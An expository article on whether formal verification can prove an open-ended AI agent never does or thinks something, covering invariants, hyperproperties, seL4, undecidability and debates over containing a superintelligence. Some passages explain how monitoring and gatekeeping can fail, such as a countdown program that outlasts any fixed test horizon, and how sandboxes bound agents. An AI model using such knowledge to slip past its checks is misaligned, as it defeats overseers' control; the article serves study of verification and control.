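# Formal verification of what an open-ended AI system will never do or think

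## What it means to prove something about a program

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport recalls in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) that by the 1970s his field had a standard way of proving things about programs that take an input, produce an output and stop. Researchers have since applied proof to an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack, all examples from Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). An AI system that accepts unrestricted tasks, and can write and run code to carry them out, is much less clearly defined. Whether anyone can prove that such an open-ended system will never do, or even think, a certain thing depends on what a proof about a program is, which small programs show best.

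### States, traces and specifications

A claim that a program is correct is a claim about what happens when a machine carries out its instructions. Lamport (2008), in *Computation and State Machines*, reduces this to a set of states, a choice of which states the program may start in, and a rule for which state may follow which. The state is everything that determines what the program does next. For an ordinary computer, that means the contents of its memory and registers, including the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The rule may allow several successors to one state, which is how the model represents the outside world. Reading an input is a step that puts an arbitrary value into memory, so a proof must cover every possible value.

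A trace is the sequence of states in one run of a program or, for an outside observer, the sequence of visible events. Most programs have far more possible traces than anyone could list. A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats it as the set of acceptable traces. The program meets the specification if every trace it can produce is in that set, so a single trace outside the set is enough for it to fail.

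A test, by contrast, produces one trace. In *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra illustrated the limits of testing with the multiplication instruction of a computer at his university. The machine multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) per second, trying each of them once would take some 30,000 years. This is why he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that all of them can be tested, in which case the tests together are a proof. For other programs, Dijkstra proposed examining the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box, because the structure sometimes makes it possible to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

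### A proof by hand

Suppose an agent shops with a budget of 10 units. It keeps a number in memory, *spent*, which starts at 0. Something repeatedly proposes a purchase at some price *p*. If *spent* + *p* is at most 10, the agent buys the item and adds *p* to *spent*; otherwise it skips the item. The claim is that *spent* never exceeds 10.

The proof covers an unlimited number of possible shopping histories without examining them individually. It shows that *spent* is at most 10 at the start and that every step preserves this condition. At the start, *spent* is 0. Suppose that *spent* is at most 10 before some step. If the agent skips the item, *spent* does not change. If the agent buys it, the check must have succeeded, so the new value, *spent* + *p*, is at most 10. The condition therefore holds after any number of steps.

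An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. An invariant holds in every state the program can reach. MIT OpenCourseWare course notes call this rule the Invariant Principle and present it as ordinary mathematical induction in a form convenient for state machines.

Without the check, the agent buys whatever comes along. The starting case still holds, because 0 is at most 10, but the step fails. If *spent* is at most 10 before a purchase, we can conclude only that the new value is at most 10 + *p*. For example, an agent that has spent 8 and buys something for 5 has then spent 13.

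The proof does not depend on where the proposals come from. They could come from a random number generator, a thief, or a neural network that nobody understands. The proof does require that every purchase go through the check.

The proof also needs the right condition, and finding one can take some thought. Suppose the programmer keeps two numbers, *spent* (starting at 0) and *left* (starting at 10), and lets the agent buy something at price *p* whenever *p* is at most *left*. Each purchase adds *p* to *spent* and subtracts it from *left*. Spending still never exceeds 10, but the condition "*spent* is at most 10" is now too weak to prove this, because it doesn't guarantee that *spent* will still be at most 10 after the next purchase. A state with *spent* at 8 and *left* at 5 satisfies the condition, and a purchase at 5 would bring *spent* to 13. The program never reaches that state, but the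 condition alone doesn't rule it out. The programmer can instead prove the stronger condition that *spent* + *left* = 10 and *left* is never negative. A purchase doesn't change the sum, and the check keeps *left* from going below zero, so *spent* never exceeds 10.

A subtler assumption is that the agent checks the budget and buys in a single step. Suppose two copies of the original agent share one budget, have spent 6 of it, and are each about to buy an item for 3. If both check before either buys, each calculates a total of 9 and goes ahead, and together they reach 12, which is over budget. Lamport writes that errors in concurrent programs often arise this way, because the programmer thought of something as one step that the machine carries out as several.

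### Never, eventually, and comparisons between runs

"Spending never exceeds 10" is a safety property, which means it requires that something never happens. Alpern and Schneider define a property *P* as a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Formally, if a trace σ is not in *P*, there is some *i* such that the first *i* states of σ, followed by any continuation β, form a trace that is also not in *P*. For example, once the total reaches 13, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

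A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that every request gets an answer. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β that puts the whole trace αβ in *P*. An unanswered request may still be answered later, so no finite log can show that the requirement was broken. A safety proof needs an invariant, while a liveness proof usually needs a quantity that goes down as the program runs and cannot go down forever, such as the number of requests still ahead in a queue.

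Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of traces is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The agent waits for approval, which eventually comes, and buys nothing before that" combines the safety property that the agent never buys before approval with the liveness property that approval eventually comes. The distinction matters because a safety property alone is often easy to satisfy, as when an agent stays within its budget by refusing every purchase.

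Secrecy fits neither description. Suppose the agent knows a password, and nothing it publishes may depend on that password. If one run ends with the public output "42", we can't tell from the trace whether the agent leaked anything, because that depends on what it would have published had the password been different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave requirements of this sort their name. It contrasts them with a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. That rule also concerns confidentiality, but it applies to single traces, so anyone with the log of a run can see whether the run broke it.

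One common version of the secrecy requirement has a compact formula, which Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes as

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → **G** (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, *l* is the public input, *o* is the public output, and **G** means "at every moment". Any two runs with the same public input must show the same public output throughout, whatever the secret in each. The invariant method still works if the verifier treats two side-by-side copies of the program as one larger program and proves as an invariant that their outputs agree.

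Restricting a system to fewer possible runs can make it violate some requirements that compare runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it is secure by the standard that the secret must not affect which outputs are possible. If the system is restricted to the third choice, it reveals the secret every time, even though each remaining run was possible before. A requirement on individual runs cannot fail this way, because removing runs from an acceptable set leaves an acceptable set.

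### Checkers

In practice, people use software called a checker to decide whether a program meets its specification. A checker is sound if it never approves a program that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets it. Bertrand Meyer points out in *Communications of the ACM* that either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For the shopping agent, a checker might approve only programs that test the balance before each purchase. This checker is sound but not complete, because it rejects a program that buys three items at 2 units each without testing the balance and then halts, even though that program can't overspend.

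Whether a tool's mistake is a failure of soundness or of completeness depends on the tool's purpose. Meyer gives the example of a tool that mistakes live code for dead code, which is code that can never run. In a style checker this is a false alarm, a failure of completeness, but in a compiler that deletes dead code it is a failure of soundness, because the compiler will remove something the program needs. Meyer would keep soundness if he had to choose between the two, though he adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that produces too many false alarms. An unsound checker cannot guarantee that an AI system will never do something.

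Model checking is the automatic approach, in which the user supplies a finite description of the system and a tool determines whether all of its possible runs satisfy the specification. If prices are whole numbers, the shopping agent has only eleven reachable values of *spent*, and a model checker can check them all. Larger systems are harder to check because each additional bit of memory can double the number of states, a problem called state-space explosion.

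In theorem proving, a person or a program constructs a logical argument, much like the one about the budget, in a language that a computer can process. The argument does not enumerate states, so it can cover infinitely many of them. The budget proof, for example, would still hold if prices could be fractions. However, Heiser's lecture slides *Verification and seL4* (2019) describe the work as very labour-intensive.

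A proof checker then confirms that each step of the finished argument follows by the rules of the logic. The checker can be a small program, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. It rejects invalid proofs wherever they come from, which is why, Kleppmann argues, proofs written by AI are usable even when the AI makes things up.

### What a proof cost: seL4

The best-known example of theorem proving on real software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways that an abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and every call to it finishes. The proof lets programs running on top of the kernel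 do anything, so it covers buggy and malicious ones too, just as the budget proof covered any purchase that someone might propose.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. The proof has 200,000 lines, written for the theorem prover Isabelle, and took about 20 person-years, 11 for the proof of seL4 itself and 9 for tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take 6 person-years the next time. They proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first and larger of the project's two stages. Many were of the kind the two-number budget needed, conditions that were useful only for ensuring that some other condition still held after a step.

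Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that testing and student projects found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and that the verification found another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The more of the system a change affected, the more proof work it required. Adding a system call that bundled existing ones took less than a week of extra proof work. Verifying new support for interrupts and memory management took one and a half to two person-years.

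Even so, Klein and colleagues assumed in their 2009 proof that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. These make up the trusted base, the parts that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. Further proofs can shrink the trusted base. For example, slides from NICTA (2014), the Australian institute where the work began, list a correctness proof for the compiled binary, which removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct.

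Errors in the specification are harder to rule out. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it more easily. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls the difference between the specification and what people wanted the "specification gap", and doubts that a better programming language can close it, because it concerns how the program interacts with the outside world. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the term "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they proved and the parts they trusted. This is good practice for an operating-system kernel, but for an AI system,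 choosing the property may be most of the problem, because it is far from obvious what to write down.

### The parts of a language-model agent

The AI systems at issue are mostly language-model agents. The core of such an agent is a neural network, a very long calculation built from simple arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that normally stay fixed while the agent works. The network combines incoming text with the weights to compute many intermediate numbers, called activations, and from these a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

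Much of what the network produces this way is reasoning, written in more or less ordinary language before it answers or acts. This reasoning feeds back into the network with the rest of the text, so it influences what follows. But the network also computes a good deal in its activations that never appears in the text.

Text also has no effect by itself. The surrounding software searches the output for commands, such as a request to run a program, send a message or place an order. It carries them out and adds the results to the text the network processes next. If the shopping agent contained a language model, the budget check would go in this software, as a few lines of conventional code that a person can verify by hand, and the model's billions of weights would only supply the next *p*.

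In terms of states and traces, an AI agent's weights count as part of the program. The state includes the activations, the text so far, the memory of the surrounding software, and any files and running programs the agent has created. The visible trace is what the agent says and does.

A proof could therefore establish two different things about an agent. A behavioural guarantee establishes that the agent will never do X, and concerns only its visible traces. An internal-state guarantee establishes that the agent will never think X, whether or not the thought shows in its behaviour. Proofs can cover internal states. *Spent* is a number inside a machine, and so is everything that the invariants of seL4 describe. But a programmer created *spent* and decided what it stands for, whereas nobody set aside part of the activations to represent X. Before anyone can prove that the agent never thinks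 X, someone has to specify which activations, in which arrangement, would count as thinking it.

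## What cannot be decided about arbitrary programs

A question about programs is decidable if one algorithm, given any program, always stops with the right yes or no answer. For verification, that algorithm would be the ideal checker, because it would be sound, complete and certain to finish. No such checker can exist for most of the questions people would like to ask, even if someone has settled exactly which events count as doing X or which activations count as thinking it. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions are decidable, places no limit on the time and memory a program can use. Its best-known undecidable question is whether a program ever stops.

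### The halting problem

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, and a program can even take its own text. Suppose somebody has written a program D that decides halting. Given any program *p* and any input *x*, D always stops, and correctly returns either "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use D to write another program, G, which takes the text of a program *p* and works as follows:

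1. G uses D to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text.
2. If D returns "halts", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If D returns "runs forever", G stops.

When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if D returns "halts" for this case and stops if D returns "runs forever". D is wrong either way. Since D was supposed to be right about every program, D cannot exist.

The proof makes no assumption about how D works. D could read the code, run it for a while, or use a neural network larger than any in existence. As long as a computer can run D, a programmer can build a G on which D fails.

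Half of the halting problem is solvable, since we can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting. A class of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every member. For a non-member, the procedure never outputs "yes" and may run forever. Halting is confirmable, but running forever is not. If it were, we could decide whether any program halts by alternating steps of the two confirming procedures until one of them output "yes".

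### Entering a forbidden state

The question "does this program ever enter state *q*?" is undecidable for the same reason. In the simplest case, *q* is a labelled line of code. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether the run ever reaches that line. Take any program *p* and input *x*. Rename the label *q* wherever *p* already uses it, add a new line *q* at the end, and replace every instruction that stops the program with a jump to *q*. The altered program reaches *q* exactly when *p* would have halted on *x*. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. This kind of argument is called a reduction.

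Line *q* can do anything, such as send an email or set a number in memory to 1. The second has no effect that anyone outside could see, so the argument applies to internal states as much as to behaviour. The argument also works when *q* is a condition on memory, such as a certain thousand cells holding certain values. The programmer makes *p* use other cells and adds code at the end that fills in those thousand.

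If a program enters *q*, anyone who can read the machine's memory can confirm it by running the program and watching, just as they could confirm that it halts, but there is no general method for confirming that a program never enters *q*.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that every non-trivial extensional property of programs is undecidable, a result known as Rice's theorem. A property is extensional if it depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, meaning which output, if any, the program returns for each input. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

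Let φ_p be the function that program *p* computes, which may be undefined for some inputs, and let *A* be a set of programs that is neither empty nor the set of all programs. Suppose that whenever φ_p = φ_r, either both *p* and *r* belong to *A* or neither does. Then no algorithm decides which programs belong to *A*.

The proof is another reduction. Consider the property of returning the square of the input. For any program *p* and input *x*, we can write a program *t* that runs *p* on *x*, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own input. If *p* halts on *x*, then *t* is a squaring program. If *p* runs forever, *t* never returns anything. Anyone who could recognise squaring programs could therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any extensional property that some program has but a program that never returns anything lacks. If a program that never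 returns anything has the property, the argument works for the property's negation.

Rice's theorem does not cover how a program arrives at its output. Two programs can return identical outputs even if one takes a thousand times as long or enters *q* on the way. Some properties of these internal steps are decidable. For example, we can decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on a given input by running it for seven steps and seeing whether it stops before then. This property is non-trivial, but the theorem doesn't apply because the property isn't extensional. Whether a program ever enters *q* isn't an extensional property either, but it is undecidable, as the rerouted program showed.

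So Rice's theorem alone is not enough to prove that it is undecidable whether a program ever thinks X. Each internal property needs its own argument. The seven-step question covers a part of the run with a known end, while *q* may occur at any time.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem applies to procedures that must confirm a property when a program has it but need not refute it when the program doesn't. If an extensional property can be confirmed this way, a program has it exactly when some finite part of its input-output table already has it. "Returns 0 for some input" meets this condition, since one line of the table is enough. "Halts on every input" fails because a finite part of the table has no entries for the remaining inputs. The opposite property, "runs forever on some input", also fails. A program that never halts has this property and an empty table. Every table contains the empty one, so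 if the property were confirmable, every program would have it.

### What finite evidence can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which may run. The gatekeeper has the rules, can read the code and can test it with no time limit. It has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict must come with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program does something forbidden could be the number of steps after which it does so. A class of programs has such a rulebook exactly when the class is confirmable, because the gatekeeper can try all possible certificates in turn.

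Pérez-Acle considers three rules. The program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe. Its published output must be the same whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. It must eventually answer every request. Each rule divides all programs into those that comply and those that don't, which makes six classes. Only the class of programs that open the safe is confirmable.

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program opens the safe by running it until it does. Confirming that a program never opens the safe is harder. For any computation C, the program "run C, then open the safe" never opens the safe exactly when C runs forever. A procedure that could confirm every program that never opens the safe could therefore confirm every computation that never halts, and no procedure can do that. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it to argue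 that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

For secrecy, neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. A program that runs C and then publishes the secret bit keeps the secret exactly when C runs forever. Another program leaks the secret exactly when C runs forever. If the secret is 0, it publishes "0" at once. If the secret is 1, it runs C first and then publishes "0". If C halts, the public sees "0" either way and learns nothing. If C runs forever, the public sees "0" only when the secret is 0.

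This result depends on what the public can see. Pérez-Acle assumes observers who have no clock and can't tell a program that has stopped from one that is slow. Finkbeiner's secrecy formula is stricter because it requires the outputs of two runs to agree at every moment. A leak then happens at a definite moment, and a gatekeeper that runs both versions in step will catch it.

There is also no algorithm that can confirm every case where a program follows the rule about answering requests, or every case where a program breaks it. Suppose one program handles request number *n* by running C for *n* steps, then answers if C is still running and loops forever if C has halted. This program answers every request exactly when C runs forever. Suppose another program ignores the request, runs C, and answers only once C halts. This program breaks the rule exactly when C runs forever.

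All of these failures occur because checkable evidence settles only what a finite record of events can settle. Pérez-Acle proves this in a counterpart of the Rice–Shapiro theorem for visible events. A class of programs that depends only on visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a machine can list a collection of finite records such that a program belongs to the class if and only if its behaviour contains one of them. A finite record can show that the safe has opened, since nothing the program does later can undo that. No finite record can show that the safe will never open, because the next step may open it, or that a program answers every request, because the record can contain only finitely many requests.

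One consequence concerns the silent program, which runs forever and never does anything visible. Any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others puts the silent program in one of those two classes. That class is not confirmable, because a program that has been silent so far may still do something that puts it in the other class. The silent program complies with every rule of the form "never do X", so compliance with such a rule is never confirmable for programs in general.

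Letting the checker toss coins does not help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker were right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, we could turn it into an ordinary checker that is always right by calculating the probability of each verdict. Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question would make only the rule about the safe decidable, and the rules about secrecy and answering every request would remain undecidable.

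Pérez-Acle advises people who want certifiable rules to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can establish that the program did so. But the resulting rule may be much weaker than the one they wanted, since a program can publish the statement and then still do what they wanted to prevent, such as opening a safe.

### A program whose safety is an open problem

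In the program "run C, then open the safe", C can be a search that mathematicians care about. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, and it never opens the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

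Testing doesn't settle whether the program will ever open the safe. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without it opening the safe, and people have checked the conjecture itself up to 4 × 10¹⁸. For comparison, he ran the same test on a program that opens the safe if it finds a square of a million or more, and that program opened it at step 1,001.

AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026, but Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December. The closest results are weaker statements. *6 powers of 2 in the Linnik–Goldbach problem* (Li and Liu, 2026) proves that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes and at most six powers of 2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors,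 and that the proof passed the proof checker Lean. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) derives Goldbach's conjecture itself, but only from other unproved hypotheses. *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh, 2026) announced an outright proof in November, but it relies on approximate equalities without bounding their errors.

A program of this kind can become certifiable as soon as someone proves the conjecture it depends on. The Riemann hypothesis, another old conjecture about primes, is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never finds anything, so it too yields a program that is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster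 than they can understand why*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the proof is in Lean and that Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand it. A gatekeeper wouldn't need to understand it either, because a certificate only has to pass a mechanical check.

Goldbach's conjecture may yet go the same way, or the usual axioms of mathematics may be unable to prove or refute it. In that case it must be true, as The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* explains, because if it were false, a finite calculation could confirm a counterexample. The program would then be safe, but those axioms could not prove that it is.

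### The safe program that a rulebook omits

Every sound rulebook for the rule about the safe also omits a safe program that we can write down, without waiting for mathematicians to settle anything. Call it *r*. It goes through all possible certificates, looking for one that certifies, under this very rulebook, that *r* is safe. If it finds one, it opens the safe. Otherwise it keeps searching. (A program can refer to its own text in this way by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene.)

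If the rulebook certified *r*, then *r* would eventually find the certificate and open the safe. The rulebook would then have certified an unsafe program, so it would not be sound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies *r*, which means that *r* is safe, because its search never ends and the safe stays closed.

The argument resembles the one behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. People who trust the rulebook can see that *r* is safe and add it as a special case, but the enlarged rulebook has a different *r* of its own. Each sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs, because if it omitted only finitely many, adding them all as a list would make it complete.

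The omitted program need not be much larger than the rulebook. If the code that checks certificates has *n* bits, some omitted safe program has *n* bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built *r* for four simple sound checkers of 64 to 409 characters, including one that approves any program whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. Each *r* was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker. None of the checkers certified its own *r*, and no *r* opened the safe within 100,000 steps.

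Nobody has any use for *r*, so a gatekeeper can reject it without harm. The existence of *r* shows that a sound rulebook can't be complete, but not that the rulebook must reject programs people need.

### Time limits and finite memory

Real programs don't run forever, and limiting a rule to the first *T* steps makes every question above decidable. For the rule about the safe, the gatekeeper runs the program for *T* steps and checks whether it breaks the rule. For secrecy, it needs two runs, one for each value of the secret bit. For the rule about requests, it needs one run for each of a fixed number of requests.

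Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can read the code of every program and always reach the right answer sooner. For any checker, a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict within *T* steps, either verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about *T* steps on this program, allowing for the overhead of running one program inside another. The program can be tiny even when *T* is large, because it contains *T* only as a number, which takes few digits to write.

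He tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, writing a new program against each checker at each limit. The checker that ran the program for the full *T* steps was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time. They included one that ran the program for half as long, one that searched its text for the forbidden operation and one that tossed a coin. Checking a program in advance can be quicker than running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no harm), but only if the checker is allowed to be wrong or to give no verdict on some programs.

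Finite memory also helps in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If a program on such a machine runs for 2^m steps without stopping or receiving new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same steps forever. If it hasn't opened the safe by then, it never will. But 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For some programs, an always-correct checker can't be much faster than running all 2^m steps, since the argument about time limits also applies when *T* is 2^m. Pérez-Acle adds that such a checker needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

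These are worst cases. Many programs, such as the shopping agent with its budget check, have a structure that makes a short proof possible.

### How random programs behave

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and permitted it if it hadn't opened the safe by then.

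With a horizon of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24. For programs of length 24, it missed 2.9% with a horizon of 16 steps and 0.2% with a horizon of 32. Across all lengths, it missed two programs with a horizon of 64 steps and none with 128 or more. Most of the unsafe programs opened the safe within the first six steps.

Running the secrecy test for longer did not remove every error. From 128 steps on, the test permitted no leaking programs, but it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant ones, depending on program length, and this share did not fall as the number of steps grew. At 4,096 steps, the longest test, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of them published the same endless sequence whichever secret it held, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so wherever the test stopped, one run had published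 more than the other.

The figures leave out programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not establish with certainty, and these might include one that opens the safe very late.

The figures also don't apply to programs written to defeat the test. A program that counts down from a large number and then opens the safe needs only a few instructions, and with a large enough number it can outlast any fixed horizon. Random instructions would rarely produce such a countdown, but a person or an AI system that knew about the test could write one at once. Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". Ordinary software isn't much like random instructions either. A program that deletes old files at the end of each month may run for billions of steps before it deletes anything, even though nobody wrote it to deceive.

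### A list that contains enough

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It may be enough to admit all the programs that people need and none that break the rule. Let *P* be the set of programs that comply, and let *O* be the programs within *P* that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The set *A* of programs it does admit must then satisfy

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do this and always reach a verdict exactly when some decidable set *A* lies between *O* and *P*. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, *A* need only be confirmable. The proof is that the programs such a gatekeeper admits form a set of the required kind, and conversely, an algorithm that decides *A* can serve as the gatekeeper. If *O* equals *P*, however, the earlier impossibility results apply.

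Software engineers already use such lists. The Linux operating system lets users load small extension programs into its kernel, and a component called the eBPF verifier admits only those it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, every program comes with a proof of its own safety, and the system that receives it only has to check the proof.

A crude list can leave out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a very simple type with three, four and five states, all small enough to classify exactly. The simplest list included only machines that didn't contain the forbidden operation at all. It covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

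A rejected program, though, often has an equivalent that is on the list. For example, a programmer can add balance tests to the shopping program that safely buys three items without them, and the agent will still buy the same three items. The same repair works for any rule that forbids an operation, provided that the added code can recognise the operation before it happens. A program that was already safe never fails the added tests, so it behaves as before but runs a little slower.

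## Whether undecidability applies to one particular AI system

The impossibility results so far concern procedures that must handle every program, but an AI developer usually wants a guarantee about one system. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that the results still apply to a single system if it is intelligent enough, because it can run any program.

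### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Alfonseca and colleagues model one as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise.

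Such a strategy has two parts. Harm(R, D) decides whether running R on D will harm anyone. Control(R, D) then blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it otherwise. Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so the argument is about Harm.

The proof that Harm can't exist uses the construction that Pérez-Acle borrowed for "run C, then open the safe". A program called HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T (the standard mathematical model of a program) on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and finishes. T has no connection to the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. If Harm could always decide whether HaltHarm harms people, it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

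So far, the proof only rules out a version of Harm that works for every R. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R is universal, meaning that it can run any program it receives as input. They say this must be so because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that R can perform HarmHumans(). They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, and that in practice we will have to accept some rate of error, however small, when we decide whether a machine is harmful.

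That last step doesn't follow. A checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe also makes errors, but only by rejecting safe programs.

### The reply from Cambridge

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts the theorem but points out that developers want to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers can also write a program to be easier to verify.

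CSER also rejects the assumption about universality. It argues that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

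Alfonseca and colleagues already considered restricted programs in their original paper and thought they were no use for this purpose. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. A machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as input.

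The point about programming languages is weak, because the seL4 kernel is written in C, a general-purpose language, and its proof holds whatever programs run on top of it. But developers have mostly not taken CSER's advice to avoid arbitrary programs, since today's agents routinely write and run code. So it matters what we can prove about a system that will run any program.

### Every system, every input, or one claim

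Suppose we want to know whether an AI will send a certain email. No single algorithm can answer this correctly for every possible AI, because the undecidability results about arbitrary programs apply directly.

We could instead choose one system, U, and ask for an algorithm that determines, for any input, whether U will send the email in response. This is also impossible if U runs whatever program it receives and lets that program send emails. For any computation C, we could ask about the input "run C, then send the email", and the answer would tell us whether C halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. CSER's point about particular programs is therefore not enough by itself, because if a particular program is universal, no algorithm can predict this behavior for all its inputs.

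A safety guarantee, however, is a single claim, such as that U never sends the email on any input. A single claim can't be undecidable in the technical sense, because either an algorithm that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. The relevant questions are whether the claim is true and whether anyone can prove it.

The claim is false for U as described, because U will send the email if we give it a program that does so. The same is true of the superintelligence that Alfonseca and colleagues describe. If it can run any program, and HarmHumans() is among its operations, then some input will make it harm people. A checker can correctly label this system unsafe without solving the halting problem.

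The remedy is to limit what the programs that U runs can affect. Suppose U can still run any program, but only in a sandbox without network access, and the sandbox's only output goes through a short piece of code that displays text on the user's screen. Proving that U never sends the email may then be manageable, because the proof only has to cover the sandbox and that piece of code. The proof would hold for every program U might run, including those whose behavior nobody can predict. We still can't decide in general whether U will ever answer a given request, but the guarantee no longer depends on that.

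U is still universal, so generality alone doesn't rule out a proof. But such a proof works only for events that the boundary can detect. An email is easy to detect, but real harm isn't a single operation like HarmHumans(), which the undecidability proof uses for convenience. Harm could come from text on a screen that someone reads and acts on.

A sandbox also doesn't help guarantee anything about internal states. If U will run any program, some input makes it fill a thousand memory cells with any values we like. If X is a pattern in that memory, "U never computes X" is false, however good the sandbox is. A developer could restrict the claim to the activations of U's neural network, but would then have to prove something about the network itself.

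### Whether language models are universal

An agent that can write and run code is universal in the same sense as an ordinary computer, which can run any program until memory or time runs out. The language model hardly matters, because it only has to copy the program into the tool that runs it. The model might refuse to copy some programs, but a proof can rely on those refusals only if someone has proved that they occur for every wording of the request.

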